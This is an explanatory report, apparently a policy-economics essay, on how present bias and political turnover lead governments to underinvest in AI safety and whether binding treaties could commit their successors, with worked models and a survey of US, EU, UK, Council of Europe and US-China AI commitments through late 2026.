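# Binding international AI agreements and the risk that future governments underinvest in safety

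## What is time inconsistency, and why might it weaken AI safety policy?

Researchers have proposed treaties on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The usual argument is that every country would be safer if all of them took more care, but none wants to do so alone. A treaty also binds the later governments of each country that joins, so a government that expects its successors to neglect AI safety may want one whatever other countries do. Harstad and Kessler (2024) analyzed this motive for environmental policy in *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*. Applying it to AI goes beyond their paper.

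*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) outlines a possible AI treaty. It proposes a threshold for training compute, the total computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). Developers of models above the threshold would have to submit to audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test AI systems, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

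A state normally joins a treaty in two steps. First, a representative of the government signs the text, which usually does not yet oblige the state to carry it out. The state then ratifies the treaty, formally accepting its duties, often only after a vote in the legislature. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, but never ratified it. Once a state has ratified, the treaty is binding, meaning that its duties are legal obligations that pass to whoever governs next. A state may still withdraw, as Canada did from Kyoto after ratifying it. A non-binding agreement, such as a summit declaration, records what governments intend, and a successor can drop it without breaking any law. Even binding duties may go unenforced, because no world government exists to make countries keep their pledges (Harstad 2024, *The Politics of Global Public Goods*).

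### A plan that nobody carries out

A plan is time-inconsistent when it looks best today but whoever must carry it out later no longer prefers it. Suppose a government is considering a public laboratory that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. The laboratory would cost 8 units next year and produce benefits worth 10 units the year after.

Economists describe the government's attitude to time with two numbers. The discount factor, δ, is the ordinary weight on next period relative to this one. Here δ = 1, so the government has no ordinary impatience at all. The second number, β, captures present bias, the extra weight that a decision-maker gives to the present. It multiplies everything that lies in the future, however near or far:

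value today = (this year) + β × [δ × (next year) + δ² × (the year after) + …]

With β = 1 there is no bias, and a smaller β means a stronger one. Take β = 0.7.

For today's government, the cost and the benefit both lie in the future, so it multiplies both by 0.7. The programme is then worth 0.7 × (10 − 8) = 1.4, and the government wants it. A year later, the cost of 8 is due and counts in full, while the benefit of 10 is still a year away and counts as 7. The programme is now worth −8 + 7 = −1, so next year's government postpones it. This happens without new information or a budget crisis, and the people in office may even be the same.

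The same thing happens to any programme that returns 10 and costs between 7 and 10. Programmes that cost less than 7 go ahead, and nobody wants those that cost more than 10 at any date. Postponing the laboratory doesn't end the plan, because next year's government can schedule it for the following year, value it at 1.4, and sincerely intend to build it.

Time inconsistency is different from short-sightedness, as *A Theory of Government Procrastination* (Furusawa and Lai, 2013) emphasizes. In the example, a government with no present bias (β = 1) but plenty of ordinary impatience (δ = 0.7) would value the plan today at 0.7 × (−8) + 0.49 × 10 = −0.7 and next year at −8 + 7 = −1, so it would turn the laboratory down at both dates. That government also underinvests in safety, but it has no wish to bind its successor because it agrees with what the successor will do. The treaty argument therefore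 depends on governments wanting later safety effort and then balking at it when the time comes. Evidence that they care little about the future is not enough to support it.

The more familiar explanation for too little safety is free-riding between countries. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) considers AI safety as something that benefits every country, whoever pays for it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how each actor gains when others invest in safety and would rather leave the cost to them. In the simplest model in Harstad's chapter, each of n countries values a unit of any country's effort at a. Left alone, a country adds effort until the next unit costs it a, but the countries jointly would want it to continue until the next unit costs n × a. If each country's effort benefited only itself, the effort it chose alone would also be jointly best.

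Time inconsistency does not go away under that condition. The laboratory example had a single country in it, with no neighbours to free-ride on.

### Why patient politicians postpone

Harstad and Kessler argue that politicians who are as patient as anyone else could still have a β of 0.7 because they may lose office. A party in power decides where spare money goes and can favour its own projects and perks, so a given sum is worth more to it while it governs than while its opponents do. Safety spending this year uses money the party could have spent on its own priorities, while safety spending in five years' time may well use money its opponents would control.

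Their formula is

β = 1 − (1 − p)Δ/b

Here p is the chance that today's governing party holds power at a later date, and Δ is the extra value of money to a party while it is in office. The parameter b scales the cost of effort, so an effort of size a costs the governing party (b/2)a². The effort is pollution abatement in the original, which an application to AI replaces with safety effort, meaning costly action now that lowers later harm from AI.

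In office, the party feels the cost at its full scale, b. Out of office, it feels only b − Δ, because its opponents would have decided how to spend the money. If the party has probability p of keeping power, the scale it expects is p × b + (1 − p) × (b − Δ), which simplifies to b − (1 − p)Δ. Dividing this by b, the scale of the cost felt today, gives β = 1 − (1 − p)Δ/b. If p = 0.5 and Δ/b = 0.6, then β = 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

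An equivalent formula in Harstad's chapter, β = (1 + pΔ)/(1 + Δ), helps show how large 0.6 is. In this version, money is worth 1 to a party out of office and 1 + Δ to a party in office. For β to be 0.7 with an even chance of re-election, Δ must be 1.5, which makes money worth two and a half times as much in office as out of it. That suggests a rather polarized country or a corrupt one (Harstad and Kessler allow both readings of Δ). They don't estimate p or Δ from data, and 0.7 is an illustration.

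Political turnover gives the same results in the laboratory example, although no politician in it is impatient. Harstad and Kessler divide the harm by β to fit turnover into the standard formula. Without that rescaling, the return of 10 is a benefit worth 7 to the party whether or not it governs. The cost is 8 to a party in office and 3.2 to a party out of it, an average of 5.6. Today's government therefore compares 7 with 5.6, a net gain of 1.4, while next year's compares 7 with 8, a net loss of 1.

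If the governing party is instead 90 percent sure of staying in power, its expected cost rises to 7.52, more than the 7 it would gain, so it rejects the laboratory from the start. Secure rulers in this model are consistent in refusing. More generally, a government's effort while in office does not depend on p. A weaker hold on power only raises the effort a government wants from its successors. In Harstad and Kessler's version, then, turnover is not quite to blame for low safety spending. Turnover makes a government want a better policy later, but the government cannot secure that policy without a means of commitment.

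Furusawa and Lai link turnover more directly to delay. In their model, two parties alternate in office, and each cares less about a policy's net benefit while in opposition. The policy has an upfront cost and then yields a steady benefit. If the cost is small, the governing party acts at once. If it is large, neither party ever acts. If it is intermediate, one party may act whenever it governs while the other always waits, or both may act only some of the time, each hoping that the other will bear the cost. If a project is divisible, the parties may also complete it gradually, as one would expect with a laboratory's budget. Their real-world example is New Orleans, where the government did not act for many years even though the public knew before Hurricane Katrina in 2005 that the city was vulnerable to a severe storm.

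Harstad and Kessler's algebra also separates the two causes of underinvestment. Under business as usual, when there is no agreement, each government chooses an effort of δγC/b, where γ is the benefit of a unit of effort at home and C is the present value of the harm that a unit of benefit removes. Today's government would like its successors to choose δγC/(βb), which is larger by a factor of 1/β, or 43% more at β = 0.7. Counting the benefit to other countries multiplies this by a second factor, 1 + (n − 1)ε/γ, where the spillover ratio ε/γ is the benefit that one country's effort gives each other country, divided by the benefit at home. With eleven countries and a spillover ratio of 0.1, the second factor is 2, and the jointly best effort is about 2.9 times business as usual. If the spillover ratio is zero, the second factor is 1, but today's government would still like its successors to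 make 43% more effort than under business as usual.

### Other sources of the bias

Turnover is one possible cause of a β below 1. *Investment Policy for Time-Inconsistent Discounters* (Harstad, 2015) gives several others. Policymakers are people, and in laboratory experiments people often prefer a smaller benefit today to a larger one tomorrow, but choose the larger one when both days are further off. Voters have the same bias, and a government that wants re-election has to please them. Even concern for later generations can lead to a β below 1. If parents care about their grandchildren directly, and not only through their children, the weights they put on the future follow the same pattern.

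The least obvious source of time inconsistency is disagreement about how much the future matters. Imagine a country split equally between people who discount each year by a factor of 0.9 and people who discount by 0.5. A government that averages the two puts a weight of 0.70 on next year and 0.53 on the year after. The weight falls by 30% from this year to next but by only 24% over the following year, because the patient half accounts for more of the average the further ahead the government looks. The average is therefore biased towards the present even though every citizen is consistent. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved a general version of this result. They also put people in the role of social planner in laboratory experiments, where three quarters showed present bias and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. The result depends on each year's planner starting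 the calculation afresh. A planner who kept the original weights for each calendar year would not reverse earlier decisions, though an elected government seems unlikely to do that.

Because of these other sources, time inconsistency can affect even a party that is certain to stay in power. Such a party has p = 1 and so no turnover bias, but its leaders and its public may still have ordinary human present bias.

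Even without present bias, a government can want to bind its successor because it expects the next government to care less about the problem. Harstad and Kessler remark that a similar logic applies when a "green" government fears that a "brown" one will succeed it. The government doing the binding may see little difference between the two cases, but a present-biased successor shares its long-run aim and keeps putting off the cost, while a "brown" successor rejects the aim.

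### From flood plains to treaties

The idea of time-inconsistent policy owes most to Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. The government would like people to believe that it will never pay for levees there. But people realize that once houses are built, protecting them will be the sensible choice, so they build, and the government pays. Later policymakers choose well given the situation they face, but they have no reason to consider how the expectation of their choice affected what people did earlier. Kydland and Prescott state explicitly that the problem is not caused by myopia.

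That mechanism differs from present bias because it works through the expectations of private citizens. But the remedy, fixing the later decision in advance, carried over. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), published when the two won the Nobel prize in economics, their work shifted attention from single policy decisions to the design of institutions. The Academy traces the central-bank reforms of the early 1990s to their work.

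Economists who studied trade then applied this remedy to international agreements. A government that doubts its own resolve on tariffs can sign an agreement that penalizes backsliding. Harstad and Kessler cite evidence from Robert Staiger and Guido Tabellini that the rules of the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, helped the US government make commitments on domestic trade policy that it could not have made otherwise. Harstad and Kessler's 2025 paper in the *Journal of Public Economics* adds present bias to the theory of environmental treaties and asks how it affects the number of countries that join. Using a treaty this way makes sense only if a government cannot easily bind its successors through domestic law alone.

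### Which AI safety measures fit the pattern

An institute that evaluates frontier models is the clearest case. Its salaries and computing time come out of this year's budget, but the benefit is a harm prevented, perhaps years later under another government, and voters seldom give credit for that. Similarly, a regulator needs years to train staff who can read a developer's safety claims critically, while a minister can save the money at once by leaving posts empty. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) also treats safeguards as slow to build in its model of AI inside public administration. There, safeguards depend on statute, organizational design and long-run investment, and officials adopt the AI tools later, under pressure to modernize.

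Limits on training also bring losses before benefits. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) weighs safety work and pauses against the AI services that customers go without. Its baseline has a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and 40% after a twelve-month pause at the start. The paper assumes these figures and fits its model to them, so they aren't evidence that a pause would work that well, but they illustrate the trade-off between a year of lost services and a lower risk afterwards. The turnover formula fits this case less well than it fits an institute, because Δ is the value of public money to the party that spends it, while a training limit affects companies first and the budget only through lost tax revenue.

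Much AI safety work does not suffer from time inconsistency. Closing a security hole that attackers are already using pays off within days, so even a decision-maker who overweights the present will do it. When customers demand more reliable models, companies have a reason to provide them without a far-sighted government. Publishing a test method costs money once, and later governments cannot undo it. Such research may also partly substitute for a treaty. Harstad's 2015 paper recommends subsidies for technology that makes future pollution cuts cheaper, because later governments will then choose to cut more. Cheaper ways of testing models might similarly lead later governments to choose more safety effort.

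The exposed measures, then, are those that need new funding every year. When a government cuts one of them, we can't tell why from the cut alone. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, writes that policymakers' interest in AI safety has "waxed and waned dramatically" in recent years, and her possible explanations include changes of government, competing priorities and a sharper sense of international competition. Only some of that would be present bias, since a new government that thinks the risk is exaggerated is not putting off work it believes is needed.

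## What have governments promised on AI safety, and what did their successors do?

A cut in safety effort can have several causes, and the circumstances often narrow them down. If the successor government has different values, its party has usually attacked the policy before taking office. If the government is present-biased, it still says it supports the aim but keeps postponing the deadline. If new information explains the change, someone should be able to name a fact that emerged after the promise and would have persuaded the old government too. The best-known reversal in AI policy probably wasn't caused by present bias.

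### Reversals and delays at home

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to tell the federal government about the training, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind anything that hindered the new policy.

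The Republican Party had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI in its platform of July 2024, saying that the order held back innovation. This is the case Harstad and Kessler mention, in which a "brown" government succeeds a "green" one. The new administration didn't intend to impose the duty later, so it wasn't procrastinating, and new information explains little because the party had decided on the repeal six months before the handover. Biden had good reason to want to bind his successor, but a president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it the same way.

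One product of that period, the US AI Safety Institute, still exists. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2023 to test frontier models and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its survival is only weak evidence against the expectation that bodies funded by annual budgets are the most exposed, because present bias predicts an institute smaller than its founders planned, not necessarily a closed one.

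Britain's case is closer to procrastination. In its manifesto of June 2024, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won the election, the King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 still listed no such bill. The prime minister has changed, but Labour still governs and no opponent of the idea has taken power. The promise seems to have slipped without any decision to drop it.

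Trump's election could also explain the delay, without any present bias. He won four months after the King's Speech, and the Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with his administration. If a British law would now cost more in trade and investment than Labour had expected in opposition, a government without present bias might have shelved it too. We would expect such a government to abandon the promise eventually, whereas a procrastinating one would keep renewing it.

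The European Union's delay is even harder to classify. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants or runs inside medical devices. Most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The law delayed the first group of duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by twelve months, to 2 August 2028.

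Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission both when the EU passed the Act and when the Commission proposed the delay. Lawmakers postponed the duties rather than repealing them. So the same institution, with the same stated aim, chose a later date just as the costs came due, as a present-biased government would. The Commission said that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready, and that many member states had been slow to appoint supervisors. This is new information in a sense, because nobody knew in 2024 how late the standards would be. But writing standards and hiring supervisors also take money and effort before they bring any benefit, so their lateness may be an earlier instance of the same postponement. If the EU delays the duties again in 2027 with the standards finished, present bias will look much more likely.

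### Commitments that held or grew

The EU did not postpone its rules for general-purpose models, which matter more for frontier AI. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply by default to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Developers of these models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

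Some US states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a demanding AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. A year later he signed a lighter one, SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and normally gives them fifteen days to report a critical safety incident to a state office. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois has also legislated on AI safety.

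The turnover formula, which is about public money, may partly explain why these held when others didn't, because a law that makes a few very rich companies write reports costs the state budget almost nothing. The EU's high-risk duties also fall mainly on companies, but on a great many of them, in every member state, including in industries that don't build AI. A politician who imposes those duties loses more political support, and loses it immediately. This interpretation was made after the fact and rests on a handful of cases.

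A more serious difficulty is that hardly any of these laws has passed to a new government, so the promises kept so far have mostly been kept by the people who made them. The Commission's powers are only a few months old, and New York's law hasn't taken effect yet. A new governor will take over SB 53 when Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

The most immediate threat to the state laws comes from the federal government. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't revoke a state law by executive order, as Trump did with Biden's order, but Congress could override it. Legislation can also take longer to change than an executive order. The Commission needed about eight months to get the EU's delay through after proposing it in November 2025, whereas Trump revoked Biden's order in a day.

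### The Council of Europe convention

A treaty is supposed to be harder to undo than any of these. The first binding one on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, says its members negotiated the text with the EU and other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

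The convention's duties are broad. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures that keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). These include oversight, protection of privacy, and a way for people to complain when an AI system has affected their rights. Article 16 comes nearest to AI safety in the sense used here. It requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks, including a requirement to test systems before first use "where appropriate". Parties must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Each party must report on what it has done, first within two years of joining and then periodically.

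The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the members that can make recommendations. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), Portfolio's Hungarian analysis of the convention's slow progress, points out that the Conference is not a court and cannot impose sanctions.

Much of what a frontier AI agreement would regulate lies outside the convention. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training a frontier model before its release would therefore mostly be exempt. The convention also does not specify how much safety work a party must do, so a successor government could halve its testing institute's budget and still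 plausibly claim that it maintained appropriate measures.

The treaty's coverage of private companies was disputed. Its full duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party declares when it signs or ratifies whether it will apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted this unequal treatment, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

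The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* differ in how they cover companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to them, the EU will apply the principles through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. A party can amend its declaration at any time, so a later government could switch its companies to the looser option of other measures without leaving the treaty.

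By October 2026 the database listed 21 signatories: 15 members of the Council of Europe, plus the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. China had not signed. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had first given its consent by 455 votes to 101, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

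The convention, the first binding AI treaty, is still not in force more than two years after the signing ceremony in Vilnius, so no signatory is bound by its full duties. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU isn't a member, so its ratification would count towards the five but not the three.

The United States signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, two months before Biden's party lost the election. Trump's administration has not ratified it, and the Dutch database records no renunciation of the signature. Portfolio explains that the signature only obliges the United States to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

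If anyone in the Biden administration hoped to bind its successor by signing the convention, they failed because the United States did not ratify it before the administration left office. Even the EU, which supported the convention throughout, took twenty months to ratify it after signing. A government that wants to bind its successor would have to sign early enough to ratify before its own term ends.

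American politics can't explain why nobody else has ratified the convention. Britain and Norway signed on the first day, and the same parties still lead their governments. Portfolio suggests that ratification can require parliamentary votes, legal reviews and new domestic rules, and that governments may be wary of the Conference of the Parties, which would start to develop shared expectations once the convention was in force. It also reports that Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the convention "expressive hard law". A government can present itself as a supporter of the first binding AI treaty just by signing it.

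Jimoh's account fits present bias rather well, because governments get the credit when they sign and do the work when they ratify. It fits insincerity equally well, and two years of inaction don't show whether a government keeps meaning to ratify or never meant to.

Even ratifying the convention may do little to settle a government's policy, as the EU has shown. In May 2026 the EU told the Council of Europe that it would apply the convention to companies through the AI Act. About ten weeks later, an EU law delaying the Act's duties for high-risk AI took effect. This broke no promise, because the convention wasn't in force and lets each party decide how quickly to implement it.

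### Declarations without legal force

Most of what governments have agreed on frontier AI is not legally binding. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU declared that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm and said they would work together on the risk. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU went further, saying they would develop proposals by the next summit on the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe.

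The closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025 contained none of the promised thresholds. Britain and the United States, by then under Trump, declined to sign it. The American refusal seems to reflect a successor's different values. The missing thresholds are harder to attribute to a change of government, since most of the governments that had promised them were still in office. A simpler explanation may be that France, as host, had widened the agenda from safety to investment and public benefit. The United States did join the declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but that was also voluntary.

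The thresholds came up again on 21 September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. According to Hindustan Times (2026), 22 leaders backed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Spain, South Africa and the European Commission. They want developers to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents.

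The 22 leaders also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. They don't say what the thresholds should be, so that question has moved little since Seoul. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, did not sign, nor did Britain or France.

Seven weeks later, on 9 November 2026, France led its own initiative. President Macron met governments and companies remotely, and the Élysée announced a joint statement. According to Global News, the governments that endorsed it included Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Canada's Cohere. The signatories plan a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, so that outsiders can compare models. They also plan early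 warnings of "serious cyber and AI control incidents".

Libnanews (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. The Élysée's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work".

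The statement's supporters are relying on momentum instead. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, took part in the meeting and offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. He plans to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models differently.

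The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 deals with supply chains and puts no safety limits on models. A News reported that the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India, South Korea and Britain, agreed to protect the technologies, energy systems and transport links on which AI depends. They also set up working groups, including one on AI adoption. The Trump administration is evidently willing to sign international texts on AI when they serve American supply and security.

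Some legislators want much firmer commitments. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution calling, among many other things, for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation (The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*). Such resolutions don't bind governments inside or outside the EU.

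### Washington and Beijing

The most important agreement for frontier AI would be one between the United States and China, and the two governments took a first step in late September 2026. After Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a regular exchange on the risks and benefits of AI, which it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and which was to meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two sides separately agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House gave no date for opening the channel and left unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would disclose.

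The channel would need some domestic law to work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Then the two governments would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. California already requires such reports, but companies send them to a state office. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought September's modest results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

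Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the summit of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies. Nine days earlier, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that the dialogue there would include sharing good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). But afterwards he announced an agreement on military AI, telling the broadcaster CNBC that both leaders wanted a human involved before any major military operation began (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

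According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contained this understanding. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported something close to it, that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the understanding would work by the end of the month. It is also unclear whether the incident channel has opened or whether the two sides exchanged anything on testing. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

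Such an understanding depends heavily on the two people who reached it. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* notes that Trump has two years left in office. The next president is not obliged to continue the understanding, and might want either less from Beijing or much more. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In the week after the summit, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

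At the 2025 APEC summit, Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that could set rules, while the United States rejected regulation of AI through international bodies (Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*). China was expected to press the subject again as host in 2026. The leaders adopted an "Outlook" (People's Daily Online's *Full text* (2026)), but on AI governance it only commends APEC's efforts to advance the discussion, according to Cooperativa's *Seguridad energética y cadenas de suministro, claves en la declaración final* (2026). They also encouraged members to deal with online scams and the malicious use of new technologies (TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime*). Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,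 tech disputes linger*).

### What a successor must do to undo each commitment

| Instrument | Date | Parties | Legal force | What a successor must do to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Signed 30 October 2023, revoked 20 January 2025 | United States | Binding while in force | Sign another order, as Trump did |
| UK frontier AI bill | Promised June and July 2024 | United Kingdom | None, as no bill exists | Nothing |
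| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | In force August 2024; duties now due December 2027 and August 2028 | EU | Binding law | Pass an amending law, as the EU did for the delay |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | From 2 August 2026 | EU | Binding law | Pass an amending law, or enforce weakly |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | California | Binding state law | Repeal it in the state legislature; Congress could also override it |
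| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, effective January 2027 | New York | Binding state law | The same as in California |
| Council of Europe convention | Opened 5 September 2024 | 21 signatories; only the EU has ratified | Treaty, not yet in force | Before ratification, simply not ratify; after it, give formal notice of withdrawal |
| Summit declarations | 2023 to 2026 | Varies; the US and the UK stayed out of Paris in 2025 | None | Nothing |
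| Call by 22 leaders | 21 September 2026 | 22 leaders, without the US, China, the UK or France | None | Nothing |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Announced September 2026 | United States and China | No treaty; details unsettled | Stop attending, or leave the channel unused |
| Paris statement | 9 November 2026 | Governments including Canada and Japan, and AI companies | None | Nothing |
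| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | United States and nine partners | Political declaration on supply chains | Stop taking part |
| Trump–Xi understanding on military AI | 19 November 2026 | United States and China | None; no joint text | Nothing |
| APEC Shenzhen Outlook | 19 November 2026 | 21 economies | None | Nothing |

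## Would more countries join a treaty that binds their successors?

No treaty in force yet limits what later governments may do about frontier AI, so there is no record of which countries join such treaties or why. Economists have studied the incentives using a participation game, a simple model in which countries decide whether to join a pollution treaty. Harstad and Kessler added present bias to this game. When their version is applied to AI, the membership numbers it gives are illustrations, not forecasts.

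### The participation game

The game has n identical countries. At the start, each government decides whether to join, without seeing the others' decisions. The members then agree on a duty, the effort each must make in every later period. Countries outside the treaty keep choosing their own effort (business as usual). The treaty lasts forever, and the basic game assumes that members comply.

In a deep agreement, the members pick the duty that is best for them as a group. Each member's effort helps all the others, so each new member makes that effort more worthwhile and raises everyone's duty. Outsiders benefit from the members' extra effort without having any duty themselves.

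In this model, countries outside the treaty don't react to it, because a unit of effort is worth the same to them however much the members do. Real countries may react. For example, when some burn less fuel, others may burn more, which economists call leakage. The equivalent for AI might be developers moving to countries outside the treaty, which the model also leaves out.

A group of members is an equilibrium if no member would do better by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would do better by joining (external stability). A government considering leaving knows that the remaining members would then lower their duties, because they would no longer take its interests into account.

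Harstad's chapter has the simplest version, with no present bias and a benefit that every country shares equally. Suppose that each unit of effort by any country raises every country's payoff by 1, and that an effort of x lowers the payoff of the country making it by x²/2. A country acting alone makes an effort of 1, and each member of a treaty with m members makes an effort of m. The payoffs below leave out the benefit from other outsiders' effort, which is the same whether or not the country joins.

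| Members if the country joins | Duty of each member | Payoff if it joins | Payoff if it stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

A larger treaty is better for everyone, but the payoff from staying out grows faster than the payoff from joining. The mth country to join raises its own effort from 1 to m, at an extra cost of (m² − 1)/2. It gains m − 1 from its own extra effort. The other m − 1 members each add one unit of effort in response, which gives the new member another m − 1 in total. Joining is therefore worthwhile if 2(m − 1) is at least (m² − 1)/2, which simplifies to m ≤ 3.

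The third country is indifferent between joining and staying out, and by convention economists count it as a member. Harstad traces the result to papers by Michael Hoel (1992), Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco (1993), and Scott Barrett (1994). A treaty of three achieves little if there are many countries. With ten countries, it raises total effort from 10 to 16, while the best total for the group as a whole is 100.

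The game also doesn't determine which three countries join. This doesn't matter when all countries are identical, but it would matter for frontier AI, where a treaty among three countries without a leading developer would change very little.

Real treaties often have far more than three members, and economists have offered several explanations that do not involve present bias. According to Harstad's chapter, Larry Karp and Leo Simon showed that the number of members can be quite different if costs and benefits have other mathematical forms. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) found in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* that a treaty can be large, and grow over time, if its members cooperate only in part.

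Harstad (2023), in *International Climate Action*, gives a formula for a similar case, in which each member's duty reflects only a fraction w of the benefit to the other members. The limit on membership is then 1 + 2/w, rounded down, which gives the usual three members when w = 1, five when w = 0.5 and eleven when w = 0.2. Each member's effort is the same in all three cases, so asking members to give less weight to one another's benefit produces more effort in total. Harstad uses this to compare the Kyoto Protocol, in which 37 countries negotiated comparable cuts, with the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which 195 countries chose their own pledges. A treaty's large membership is therefore not, on its own, evidence that its members wanted to bind their successors.

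### What present bias adds

Present bias gives a government a reason to join that doesn't depend on what other countries do. If we measure effort on a scale where 1 is the level today's government wants its successors to choose, successors who aren't bound by a treaty will choose β. With β = 0.7, as in the earlier examples, today's government expects 0.7 of the effort it wants.

On this scale, an effort of e by the country's own successors is worth e − e²/2 to today's government in each later period. That expression is highest at e = 1. A unit of effort by another country is worth s, which is short for the spillover ratio ε/γ. The duty in a deep agreement with m members is then

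duty = 1 + (m − 1)s

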